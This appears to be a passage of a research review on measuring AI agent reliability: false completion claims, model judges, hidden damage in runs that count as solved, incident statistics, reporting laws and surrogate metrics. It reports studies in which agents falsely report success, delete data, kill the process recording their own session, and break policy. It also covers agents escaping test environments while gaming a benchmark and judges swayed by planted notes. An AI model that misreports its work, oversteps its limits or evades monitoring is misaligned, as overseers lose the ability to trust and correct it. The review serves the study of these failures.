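The rules for when an agent may report completion can change claim precision a great deal. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) studied this in computer-aided design (CAD), where software can measure the product exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max wrote code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a washer and a plate with four holes. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent reported as done although it failed at least one requirement. A part that couldn't be built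 didn't count as a silent failure, but reporting it as done still lowered claim precision.

Each arrangement in the table had 156 attempts.

| Arrangement | Silent failures | Claim precision | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without measurements | 22 (14.1%) | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements available, claim allowed at any time | 14 (9.0%) | 68% | 64% |
| Claim allowed only after measurements of the final version | 5 (3.2%) | 96% | 78% |

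The last two arrangements gave agents the same kind of feedback, so the rule about when to claim accounts for most of the gain in claim precision. The fall in silent failures from 14 to 5 is less certain (P = 0.056), and two of the four models ran the middle arrangement three months after the last one. Agents still had to judge from the measurements whether the part was right. In one attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that a hole was only half as long as required and still reported completion.

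Rodrigues and colleagues also tried giving the final decision to a separate checker that used the same model. Claim precision was again about 96%, but the system claimed completion in only 57% of attempts, and the checker held back 11 correct parts. With so few tasks, the exact rates depend heavily on which parts the researchers chose. One L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main arrangements (single attempts, measurement before claiming, and the checker). Without the bracket, the silent failure rate was 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% with measurement before claiming, so the difference between those two arrangements doesn't depend on the bracket.

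A similar rule for the refund agent would require it to look up the payment before reporting completion. The agent would then catch a payment the bank rejected immediately, but not one that bounces on the third day.

Sometimes the agent has already seen that a step failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented requests, each with a record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment. The models only had to write the reply to the user. Human annotators scored 3,600 replies under three sets of instructions:

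- With a general request to be accurate and helpful, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success.
- With an added instruction to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims, 9.3% did.
- With a required form that had fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, 0.8% did.

The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% under the general request to 98.8% with the form, so the form didn't work by making models refuse. The 22.8% rate depends on the mix of prompts. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a definite choice. It was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, and near zero under the other prompts, including the neutral ones. Every tool call in the study failed, so the study couldn't test whether the form would also lead agents to deny real successes. The annotators didn't see which instructions a model had received,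 but the form's layout could have revealed them.

### Can a model judge recognise a false success?

If an agent's own report is unreliable, the usual remedy is to have another model read the record. On about 300 of the customer-service runs, Advani tested five judges, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge produced a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani converted the answer into a suspicion score.

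The results are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the judge ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. Unlike claim precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

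The highest score from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the complete record, and adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised that to only 0.632.

The judges seem to have rewarded confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them placed runs that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs that ended with an admission, whatever the actual outcome. A new version of an agent could therefore score better just by sounding surer, which would distort a comparison between versions. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08.

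On the app tasks, where agents write no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long sequences of actions as a sign of success. However, this test compared false successes with honest failures. Neither group completed the task, so a perfect judge would rate both equally suspicious and score about 0.5. The 0.54 therefore doesn't show that judges fail to detect false success. Scores far below 0.5 are more informative, because they mean the judge rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it saw only the actions, and 0.274 when it also had the task description and a reminder that reading data can't change anything.

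### Simple classifiers and their limits

Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which add up weights for words and word pairs. On customer-service tasks not in their training data, the classifiers scored between 0.83 and 0.85, well above any judge. One takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. Confident phrases can help a classifier because it learns from known outcomes which phrases tend to accompany failure.

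Advani reports a much larger advantage for the classifier. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the two test sets seem to have contained different shares of false successes. That share equals the share of runs flagged, multiplied by the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found. This gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier's test set and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores higher on them.

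The classifiers perform much worse on data unlike their training data. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models. A team therefore has to check some true outcomes before using a classifier, and check more when the agent or its tasks change.

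A classifier scored 0.95 on the app tasks, but it too was separating false successes from honest failures. An operator can already make that distinction by reading the status field, which records whether the agent claimed success. The operator needs to know which success claims are true, and this test didn't measure that.

### Judges that see more

Newer studies suggest that a judge's performance depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. When a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

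When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it missed 82% of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of all faults but also every correct run. These faults were artificial, and their traces were in the record. Some, such as paying the right amount without checking eligibility, are unsafe acts in successful runs rather than false successes.

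Model judges have done well on phone tasks, where they can see the screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 runs, about half of them successful. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots per run, agreed with the human labels 90.9% of the time. A screenshot shows what the app displayed, which is better evidence than the agent's description of it. But the human reviewers worked from the same recordings, so both they and the judge could miss a change that never appeared on screen.

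The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge model can't inspect a database or reopen a file if it only reads what it receives. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave judges tools for searching the web, querying databases and inspecting files and office documents. They scored the verdicts by F1, which combines precision and recall, out of 100. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

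These gains are large but uneven, and the judges still made many mistakes. On database tasks, the closest to the refund agent's work, the two models gained only 1.8 and 6.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without any tools, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing access.

A judge can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools to inspect the finished work. They then added a false note that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required but still failed the run.

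For the two Claude models, 67% to 75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the cases in which a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The main experiments used notes attributed to an expert, so they don't show whether an agent's own completion report would influence a judge as much.

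Another approach is to have a model write a checking program before the agent starts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for several benchmarks, including tau2-bench, where the program can compare the database before and after a run. If that comparison can settle whether the agent met a requirement, the agent's messages cannot override it. The researchers chose this rule because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

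On tau2-bench, the programs' verdicts agreed well with the official ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Seven general-purpose coding agents using the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. However, Zhang and colleagues had used these tasks while developing the method, and some runs were easy to reject because the agent had done nothing. On two benchmarks not used in development, kappa was 0.47 and 0.55. When a program returned a verdict, its mistakes were mainly rejections of correct work.

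## When do good performance figures hide unsafe behaviour?

A database check can show whether the refund agent paid the right customer the right amount, but not what else the agent did. Suppose a new version, C, pays the same number of correct refunds as version A, but in one run in a thousand it copies the customer's card details into a file that outside contractors can read. The check would not detect this leak, because copying the details does not change the payments ledger.

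Bayes' rule makes this precise. If R is a correct refund and H is a leak, then

odds of H after seeing R = odds of H before × P(R | H) / P(R | no H)

If the leak has no bearing on the payment, a refund is as likely to be correct with a leak as without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so finding more correct refunds doesn't change the estimated odds of a leak. The retailer can still use the ledger to detect harms that involve the payment itself, such as paying too much. Other harms need their own measures, just as researchers had to measure torcetrapib's effect on deaths because they couldn't infer it from the drug's effect on cholesterol.

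Benefit and harm can rise together. An agent that switches off a fraud check to free stuck payments will complete more valid refunds, but it will also make theft easier. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. Smyth and colleagues mention that one of these cases happened during an attempt to game a benchmark.

Asking a model how it would behave is a poor way to measure harm. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about short hypothetical situations may not predict what an agent built on it does when it has real tools and far more information. They concede their evidence is preliminary.

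### Why drug trials collect separate safety data

Drug regulators don't infer a drug's safety from its benefits. They require separate safety data, and the amount depends partly on how rare a harm they want to detect. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), usually called E1, sets out what they expect for drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. ICH is the body through which regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on common standards. The guideline expects roughly these numbers of people to take a new drug before approval:

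- 1,500 in total, including short-term use;
- 300 to 600 for six months;
- 100 for at least a year.

Most adverse events first appear within a few months, so the six-month group is the larger of the two long-term groups. It should be big enough to show whether the more frequent events increase or decrease over time. The one-year group is there because some serious harms may appear only after six months.

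Trials can still miss rare harms. Under the guideline, they aren't expected to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Among 1,500 people, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 78% chance of occurring at least once, but one case is rarely enough to prove that the drug caused it. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of occurring.

Under the ICH guideline, a drug may also need more safety data when the size of its benefit is uncertain, for example because its efficacy rests on a surrogate endpoint. By the same reasoning, a retailer that knows its agent's benefit only from completion reports should collect more safety data than one that checks the ledger.

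### Damage in runs that count as solved

Few studies of agents have looked for harm separately from success. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so for 2,518 runs on three benchmarks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The agent did command-line tasks in 1,851 of the runs, repaired real software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The researchers took the first two groups from existing collections of runs by Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, and generated the third themselves.

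The safety audit covered solved runs as well as failed ones. A keyword scan flagged candidate actions, and a model judge read the whole run to decide whether each was unsafe. The judge also recorded whether the task required the action, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common types were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another run that counted as solved, the agent killed the process that was recording its own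 session.

How often this happens is less certain. One judge found 3 solved runs with a destructive, irreversible action and the other found 14. The study's figures imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. Even the lower rate would matter to an operator with thousands of runs a week.

The unsafe actions were also hard to find by other means. In the study's step-by-step labels, which record mistakes in the task, 54% of them were labelled as correct steps. A search for fixed text patterns would have missed 77%. The candidates were found with a keyword scan, so that figure is hard to explain unless the scan used a much broader list of words. Any harm the scan missed may be absent from the count of 65.

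Rahman and colleagues also compared coding agents with agents doing command-line tasks, which they call computer use. The coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because a coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong even if it missed the error in its own reasoning. They describe this comparison as directional because it rests on smaller samples.

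Feedback from tests helps only with faults that the tests cover. No test fails when an agent deletes a directory that the tests don't use, so a coding agent can have a high success rate and still do damage. The code itself can also be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 cases in which agents' code passed its tests but remained vulnerable to attack. Often the agent had renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous call in place.

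### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can also reach the correct final state by breaking the rules it was supposed to follow. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, and ran each task four times. A run passed their stricter test only if it succeeded on the benchmark and met six further conditions:

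- the agent's actions complied with policy;
- it described the policy correctly;
- it did what it said it had done;
- it reported data accurately;
- it respected the user's stated wishes;
- it answered the user's questions.

A single violation was enough to fail a run.

| Model | Tasks | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
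| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points on ordinary success, which is judged only by the final state of the database, but trailed it by eleven points on success without violations. A retailer choosing between them on ordinary success alone would have picked the model that broke the rules more often.

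The range of 27% to 78% is not a rate of dangerous behaviour, because the test counts an unanswered question the same as a forbidden refund. In the airline runs, actions that broke policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations, and many of the others were false statements about rules, prices or flights. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and agreed with 94% to 95% of the verdicts. This suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

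### What developers noticed in real sessions

Benchmark runs have no real user to correct the agent or object to its actions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions in which developers used coding agents, from 1,639 code repositories. They counted an episode of misalignment when a developer wrote to correct the agent or object to what it had done. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversations supported. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

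Most often, agents broke an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), and in 23% an agent misreported its own work. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage to the system that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet committed.

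These figures are only partly reassuring. The model that graded severity matched the experts' labels in 64% of a test sample, so the true number of severe episodes could be quite different from 11. The method also finds only what developers noticed and mentioned, so it would miss a case where an agent exposed a password and nobody spotted it.

Developers also prevented some of the damage themselves. Only 9% of episodes showed how the problem was resolved. In 91% of these cases the agent needed the developer's pushback, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. The other episodes may have ended differently, but these figures suggest that agents could do more harm with less supervision. Among the episodes with system damage, 7.8% of those in command-line sessions affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% of those in code editors. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks at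 the command line, but the two groups also used different agents for different work.

### What "no incidents" means

Suppose the retailer reviews a week of 10,000 runs and finds no safety incident. The true rate need not be zero. If each run has the same probability p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of a week without one is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

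(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

A week without incidents therefore rules out incident rates above about 300 per million runs with 95% confidence. The same rule underlies ICH's figure of 100 patients followed for a year. If none of them has a serious adverse event, there is reasonable assurance under the guideline that the true one-year rate is no greater than 3%.

This calculation assumes that the monitor catches every incident. If it catches only a share d, the retailer sees incidents at the rate d × p, and the limit becomes

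p ≈ 3 / (10,000 × d)

If the monitor catches one incident in five, d is 0.2 and the limit is 1,500 per million. At that rate the agent would cause an average of 15 incidents a week, and the retailer would still have a 5% chance of seeing none. One in five is a realistic figure for a simple monitor. The pattern search in Rahman and colleagues' audit would have caught 23% of the unsafe actions that the judge found, and perhaps a smaller share of all those that occurred. If a monitor can't detect some type of harm, d is zero for that harm, and a clean record sets no limit on how often it occurs.

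### Copies that fail together

Even 1,500 per million is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. Patients in a drug trial differ, but every run of the refund agent uses the same model, instructions and tools. If the model mishandles one kind of request, it will probably do so repeatedly. In a week when nobody sends that kind of request, the record will be clean. If the retailer then starts selling gift cards and the agent can't handle them safely, hundreds of runs could go wrong in a day.

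In an extreme case, the 10,000 requests consist of 100 kinds with 100 requests each, and the agent behaves the same way on every request of a given kind. The retailer then has only 100 independent observations. Even with a perfect monitor, the upper limit is about 3%, or 30,000 per million, the same limit ICH gets from 100 patients.

Real agents vary from run to run, so the truth lies between the two extremes. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of independent runs as

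n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of each kind, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same kind. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 runs are worth about 917 independent ones, and the limit with a perfect monitor is about 3,300 per million.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that models have characteristic weaknesses. In the airline runs, 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations involved misstating or breaking policy. Mistral-Large-3 was more prone to inventing or miscalculating data, and GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had confirmed but never took it. Each model's profile comes from 32 to 63 runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

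Tang and colleagues found that real sessions had a 52% chance of misalignment when the previous session in the same repository had misalignment, compared with 34% when it did not. The model may not be the cause, because the same developer, code and instructions often carry over from one session to the next. Treating the sessions as independent would still give too low a limit.

### Counts that fall for the wrong reason

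Operators often track safety by counting incidents. The number they record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected

Suppose the refund agent causes 40 incidents a week and staff find half of them, so they record 20. The agent then starts causing 50 a week, but the staff are busier and find only 30%, so they record 15. The number of recorded incidents has fallen by a quarter, while the actual number has risen by a quarter. Better monitoring can also make a safer agent look worse.

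Counting attempted harms as well as completed ones gives a measure that doesn't depend on how well an app's own defences work. The benchmark in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts every attempt to change data in an app that the agent was not given, even if the app refuses. Someone still has to keep and read the log of these attempts.

Alert counts depend on the detector and its settings. Rahman and colleagues gave several model judges the same 600 coding runs, of which 306 had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged about 412 runs as failures and Claude Opus 4.6 about 147, calculated from the reported precision and recall. An operator who switched from the first judge to the second would see alerts fall by nearly two-thirds even if the agents had not changed. The share of real failures caught would also drop, from 82% to 32%.

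Human approval rates have a similar weakness. Suppose a person reviews each of the 10,000 refunds an agent proposes in a week, and 200 of them are wrong. An attentive reviewer rejects 160 of the wrong refunds and mistakenly rejects 98 correct ones, 258 in total. A tired reviewer rejects 40 wrong refunds and 20 correct ones, 60 in total. The approval rate rises from 97.4% to 99.4%, so the agent appears to have improved, but the number of wrong refunds approved rises from 40 to 160.

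At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as output grew. Tang and colleagues report that misalignment per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. The agents may well have improved, but the rate could also have fallen because developers read less of the output and so objected less often. Researchers can't tell from the logs which explanation is correct.

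### Reporting duties that start with discovery

New laws on incident reporting will produce counts with the same limitation. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

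New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor's memo of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. In the final version, as PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarises it, the 72 hours also start if a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. That makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off a firm conclusion, but an incident that nobody suspects still goes unreported.

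One of California's four categories of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The duty to report begins when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen if the deception works.

The counts will also leave out most harms that agents cause. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A deleted customer database would normally fall far below that threshold.

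California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. A developer that monitors thoroughly could report more incidents than a careless one with a worse safety record, and readers of the summary will probably be unable to tell the two apart.

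## How can a team test whether its metric predicts real outcomes?

When the retailer tried version B of its refund agent, completion reports rose but correct refunds fell. That single comparison doesn't show whether completion reports are useless for judging changes, because the next change might raise both figures. To find out, the retailer needs a record of many past changes and how each affected completion reports and the correct refunds in the ledger.

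*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains how to use such a record by treating each past change to an AI product as a trial. Software teams often test a change offline first, by running the new version on a fixed set of tasks and having a model judge score the results. They then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. A/B tests are slow and can expose users to potentially harmful changes, so teams would like to know when the offline score is enough.

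### Four claims about a score

A team can mean four different things when it calls a score valid, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Judge's verdicts and human verdicts on the same outputs | Do the judge and the staff agree about individual conversations? |
| Cross-system | Rankings of different models | Do people also prefer the models that score best? |
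| Unit-level | Surrogate and outcome for the same users within one experiment | Does the version affect a customer's refund only through the surrogate? |
| Trial-level | Effects of many changes on the score and on the outcome | Do changes that raise the score also raise correct refunds? |

Teams usually check the first two claims, but the decision to release a change depends on the last. The unit-level claim is Prentice's independence criterion, which a team normally can't check for an offline score because the judge scores outputs on test tasks while the outcome comes from live customers. No single case has both a score and an outcome.

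Schultzberg proves with two constructed examples that the unit-level and trial-level claims are logically independent. In one, every change raises the surrogate by one or two points and affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so Prentice's criteria hold in every experiment. But raising the surrogate improves the outcome under half of the changes and harms it under the other half, regardless of the size of the rise. A team that sees a two-point rise therefore still faces a 50% chance of harm.

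In the other example, every change moves the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, so a change's effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But within each experiment, a user's surrogate value is only a noisy measure of what the change did for that user. Users with the same surrogate value still have different expected outcomes depending on which version they received, so the independence criterion fails.

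### When to release, reject or test

Schultzberg illustrates the decision rule with an invented customer-support agent. The offline score is the share of test tickets that the agent resolves correctly. The outcome is the share of real tickets resolved without a human taking over or the customer writing again within seven days. The team has a record of 200 past changes with these properties:

- Their true effects on the score average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.
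- Their true effects on the outcome average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- The trial-level R² is 0.6.

The offline test measures the effect of a new change with a standard error of 1 point. If the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, a change with a measured effect of x on the score has a predicted effect on the outcome of

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A)(x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects on the score and the outcome, and Ω_SY is the covariance between the two effects. A is the variance of measured effects on the score. In the example A is 5, with 4 from real differences between changes and 1 from noise. The prediction is then 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5), and actual effects on the outcome vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

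The team releases a change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%. It rejects a change if the chance of an improvement is at most 10%, and it runs an A/B test on everything else. This leads to two limits:

- Release if the score rises by at least 2.94 points.
- Reject if the score falls by at least 3.02 points.

At the upper limit, the predicted gain in the outcome is 0.28 points, just large enough to reduce the risk that a change does nothing or causes harm to one in ten. That risk would be about one in three for a change that raised the score by one point, even though such a change might look worth releasing.

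The rule releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so about 20% need no experiment. Most released changes are well above the upper limit, and only about 5% of them fail to improve the outcome. This limit, a version of the surrogate threshold effect, depends heavily on the surrogate's quality. It falls to 1.85 points if R² is 0.9 and rises to 4.84 if R² is 0.3. It also rises if the offline test is noisier, reaching 5.18 points at a standard error of 2.

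The 10% risk applies to a new change that resembles the past ones. If the team has only edited the agent's instructions before, the risk could be higher than 10% when the team replaces the underlying model.

### Removing noise from the record

A team never observes the true effects of its past changes. Both the offline tests and the A/B tests have sampling error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variance is real. For the outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so half is real. The apparent R² is therefore

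0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that took this figure at face value might discard a useful score.

The correction uses the standard errors that the team already has. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, they increase both variances but leave the covariance unchanged on average. The squared covariance in the example is 0.216. Dividing it by the product of the observed variances gives 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the noise from each variance first gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

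The correction removes most of the bias in R², but the estimate is still uncertain and tends to be slightly too high. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measurements. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected one averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17.

Some records also break the correction. If the team calculates the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, their errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98. The record may also contain only changes that passed an earlier offline check. In one such calculation, the correction subtracted more noise than the remaining variation could support, and an R² of 0.6 came out as 1. (Understating the noise is safer. When reported standard errors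 were 20% too small, the rule released 4% of changes instead of 15%.)

Even with a clean record, the limits are only estimates. In simulations with a 5% target and 100 past changes, an average of 3.3% of released changes failed to improve the outcome. But one record in five produced a rule whose failure rate exceeded the target, and the worst rule had a failure rate of 16.8%. With 400 past changes, which is more comparable A/B tests than most teams have run on one agent, 6% of records produced a rule that exceeded the target.

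### A judge that is harsher on the new version

Adding test tasks reduces sampling error but not a judge's bias. Suppose an agent's old version gives good replies to 63% of test tickets and its new version to 65%, a real gain of 2 points. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies it fails.

| | Old version | New version, same judge accuracy | New version, lower sensitivity |
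|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, a real gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. The team can correct for this by dividing by 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), because the judge shrinks every effect by that factor. But if the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognize a good reply from the new version, the same gain appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Running more test tickets would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

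A small difference in style could cause this. Some models give higher scores to text they wrote themselves, so replacing the agent's model can change how the judge scores it. Advani found that judges also give higher scores to confident closing messages, which suggests that the bias could have the opposite effect and make a worse version look better.

The team needs human labels for samples from both versions, so that it can estimate the judge's accuracy on each. Agreement between the judge and human reviewers on the old version can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on the new one. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the apparent loss of 0.25 points is consistent with any true effect from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

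### Pooling unlike changes

A team that pools all its changes because its record is short can create a relationship between the score and the outcome that doesn't exist within any group of changes. Suppose a team has made equal numbers of prompt edits and model replacements. Within each group, effects on the score and on the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The prompt edits average −3 points on both measures, and the model replacements average +3.

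The trial-level R² is zero in each group. When the team pools them, the difference between the groups adds 9 to the covariance and 9 to each variance, and R² becomes

9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The pooled figure comes only from model replacements doing better than prompt edits on both measures, so it can't help the team decide whether to release its next prompt edit.

Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, with an R² of 0.72 for one group and 0.02 for the other. The pooled R² was 0.27, which describes neither group. Of the weaker group's changes released under the pooled rule, 10.6% failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 5%. Under a rule fitted to that group alone, release would have required a rise of 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to an A/B test.

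Teams should therefore define their groups of changes before they look at the results, and check that the relationship between the metric and the outcome has a similar slope in each group. Even then, a group may include changes that follow different relationships without the team knowing. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship that the team didn't know about. The estimated R² was nearly right, but 26% of released changes failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 10%.

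The same problem weakens evidence from benchmarks. A benchmark can rank very different models correctly because strong models do better at almost everything, but still be useless for comparing two versions of the same agent.

### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers between 2013 and 2015. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

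The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low value, because about 93% of the observed variance in the ratings and 74% of that in the clicks was real. The fitted rule would have released a headline only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. It therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test, as it should when the surrogate doesn't predict the outcome.

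The result is weak evidence about model judges in general, because the judge rated how informative a headline was, and readers may click on a headline because it withholds something. Each of the ten groups also contained only 9 to 27 changes, too few to rule out a relationship within any one group.

Other work on the same archive suggests that a better-matched score could predict outcomes much more accurately. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, showed a small language model 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and asked which headline in each pair it would click. It picked the one with the higher click rate 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After training on the clicks from earlier experiments, the same model picked correctly 86.5% of the time. The untrained model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although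 questions reduced clicks.

Picking the winner of a clear-cut pair is easier than predicting the size of an effect, so 86.5% accuracy doesn't imply a high trial-level R². The training also used thousands of past experiments. But a headline's wording evidently contains information about clicks that the informativeness ratings didn't capture.

### Judge scores and business results

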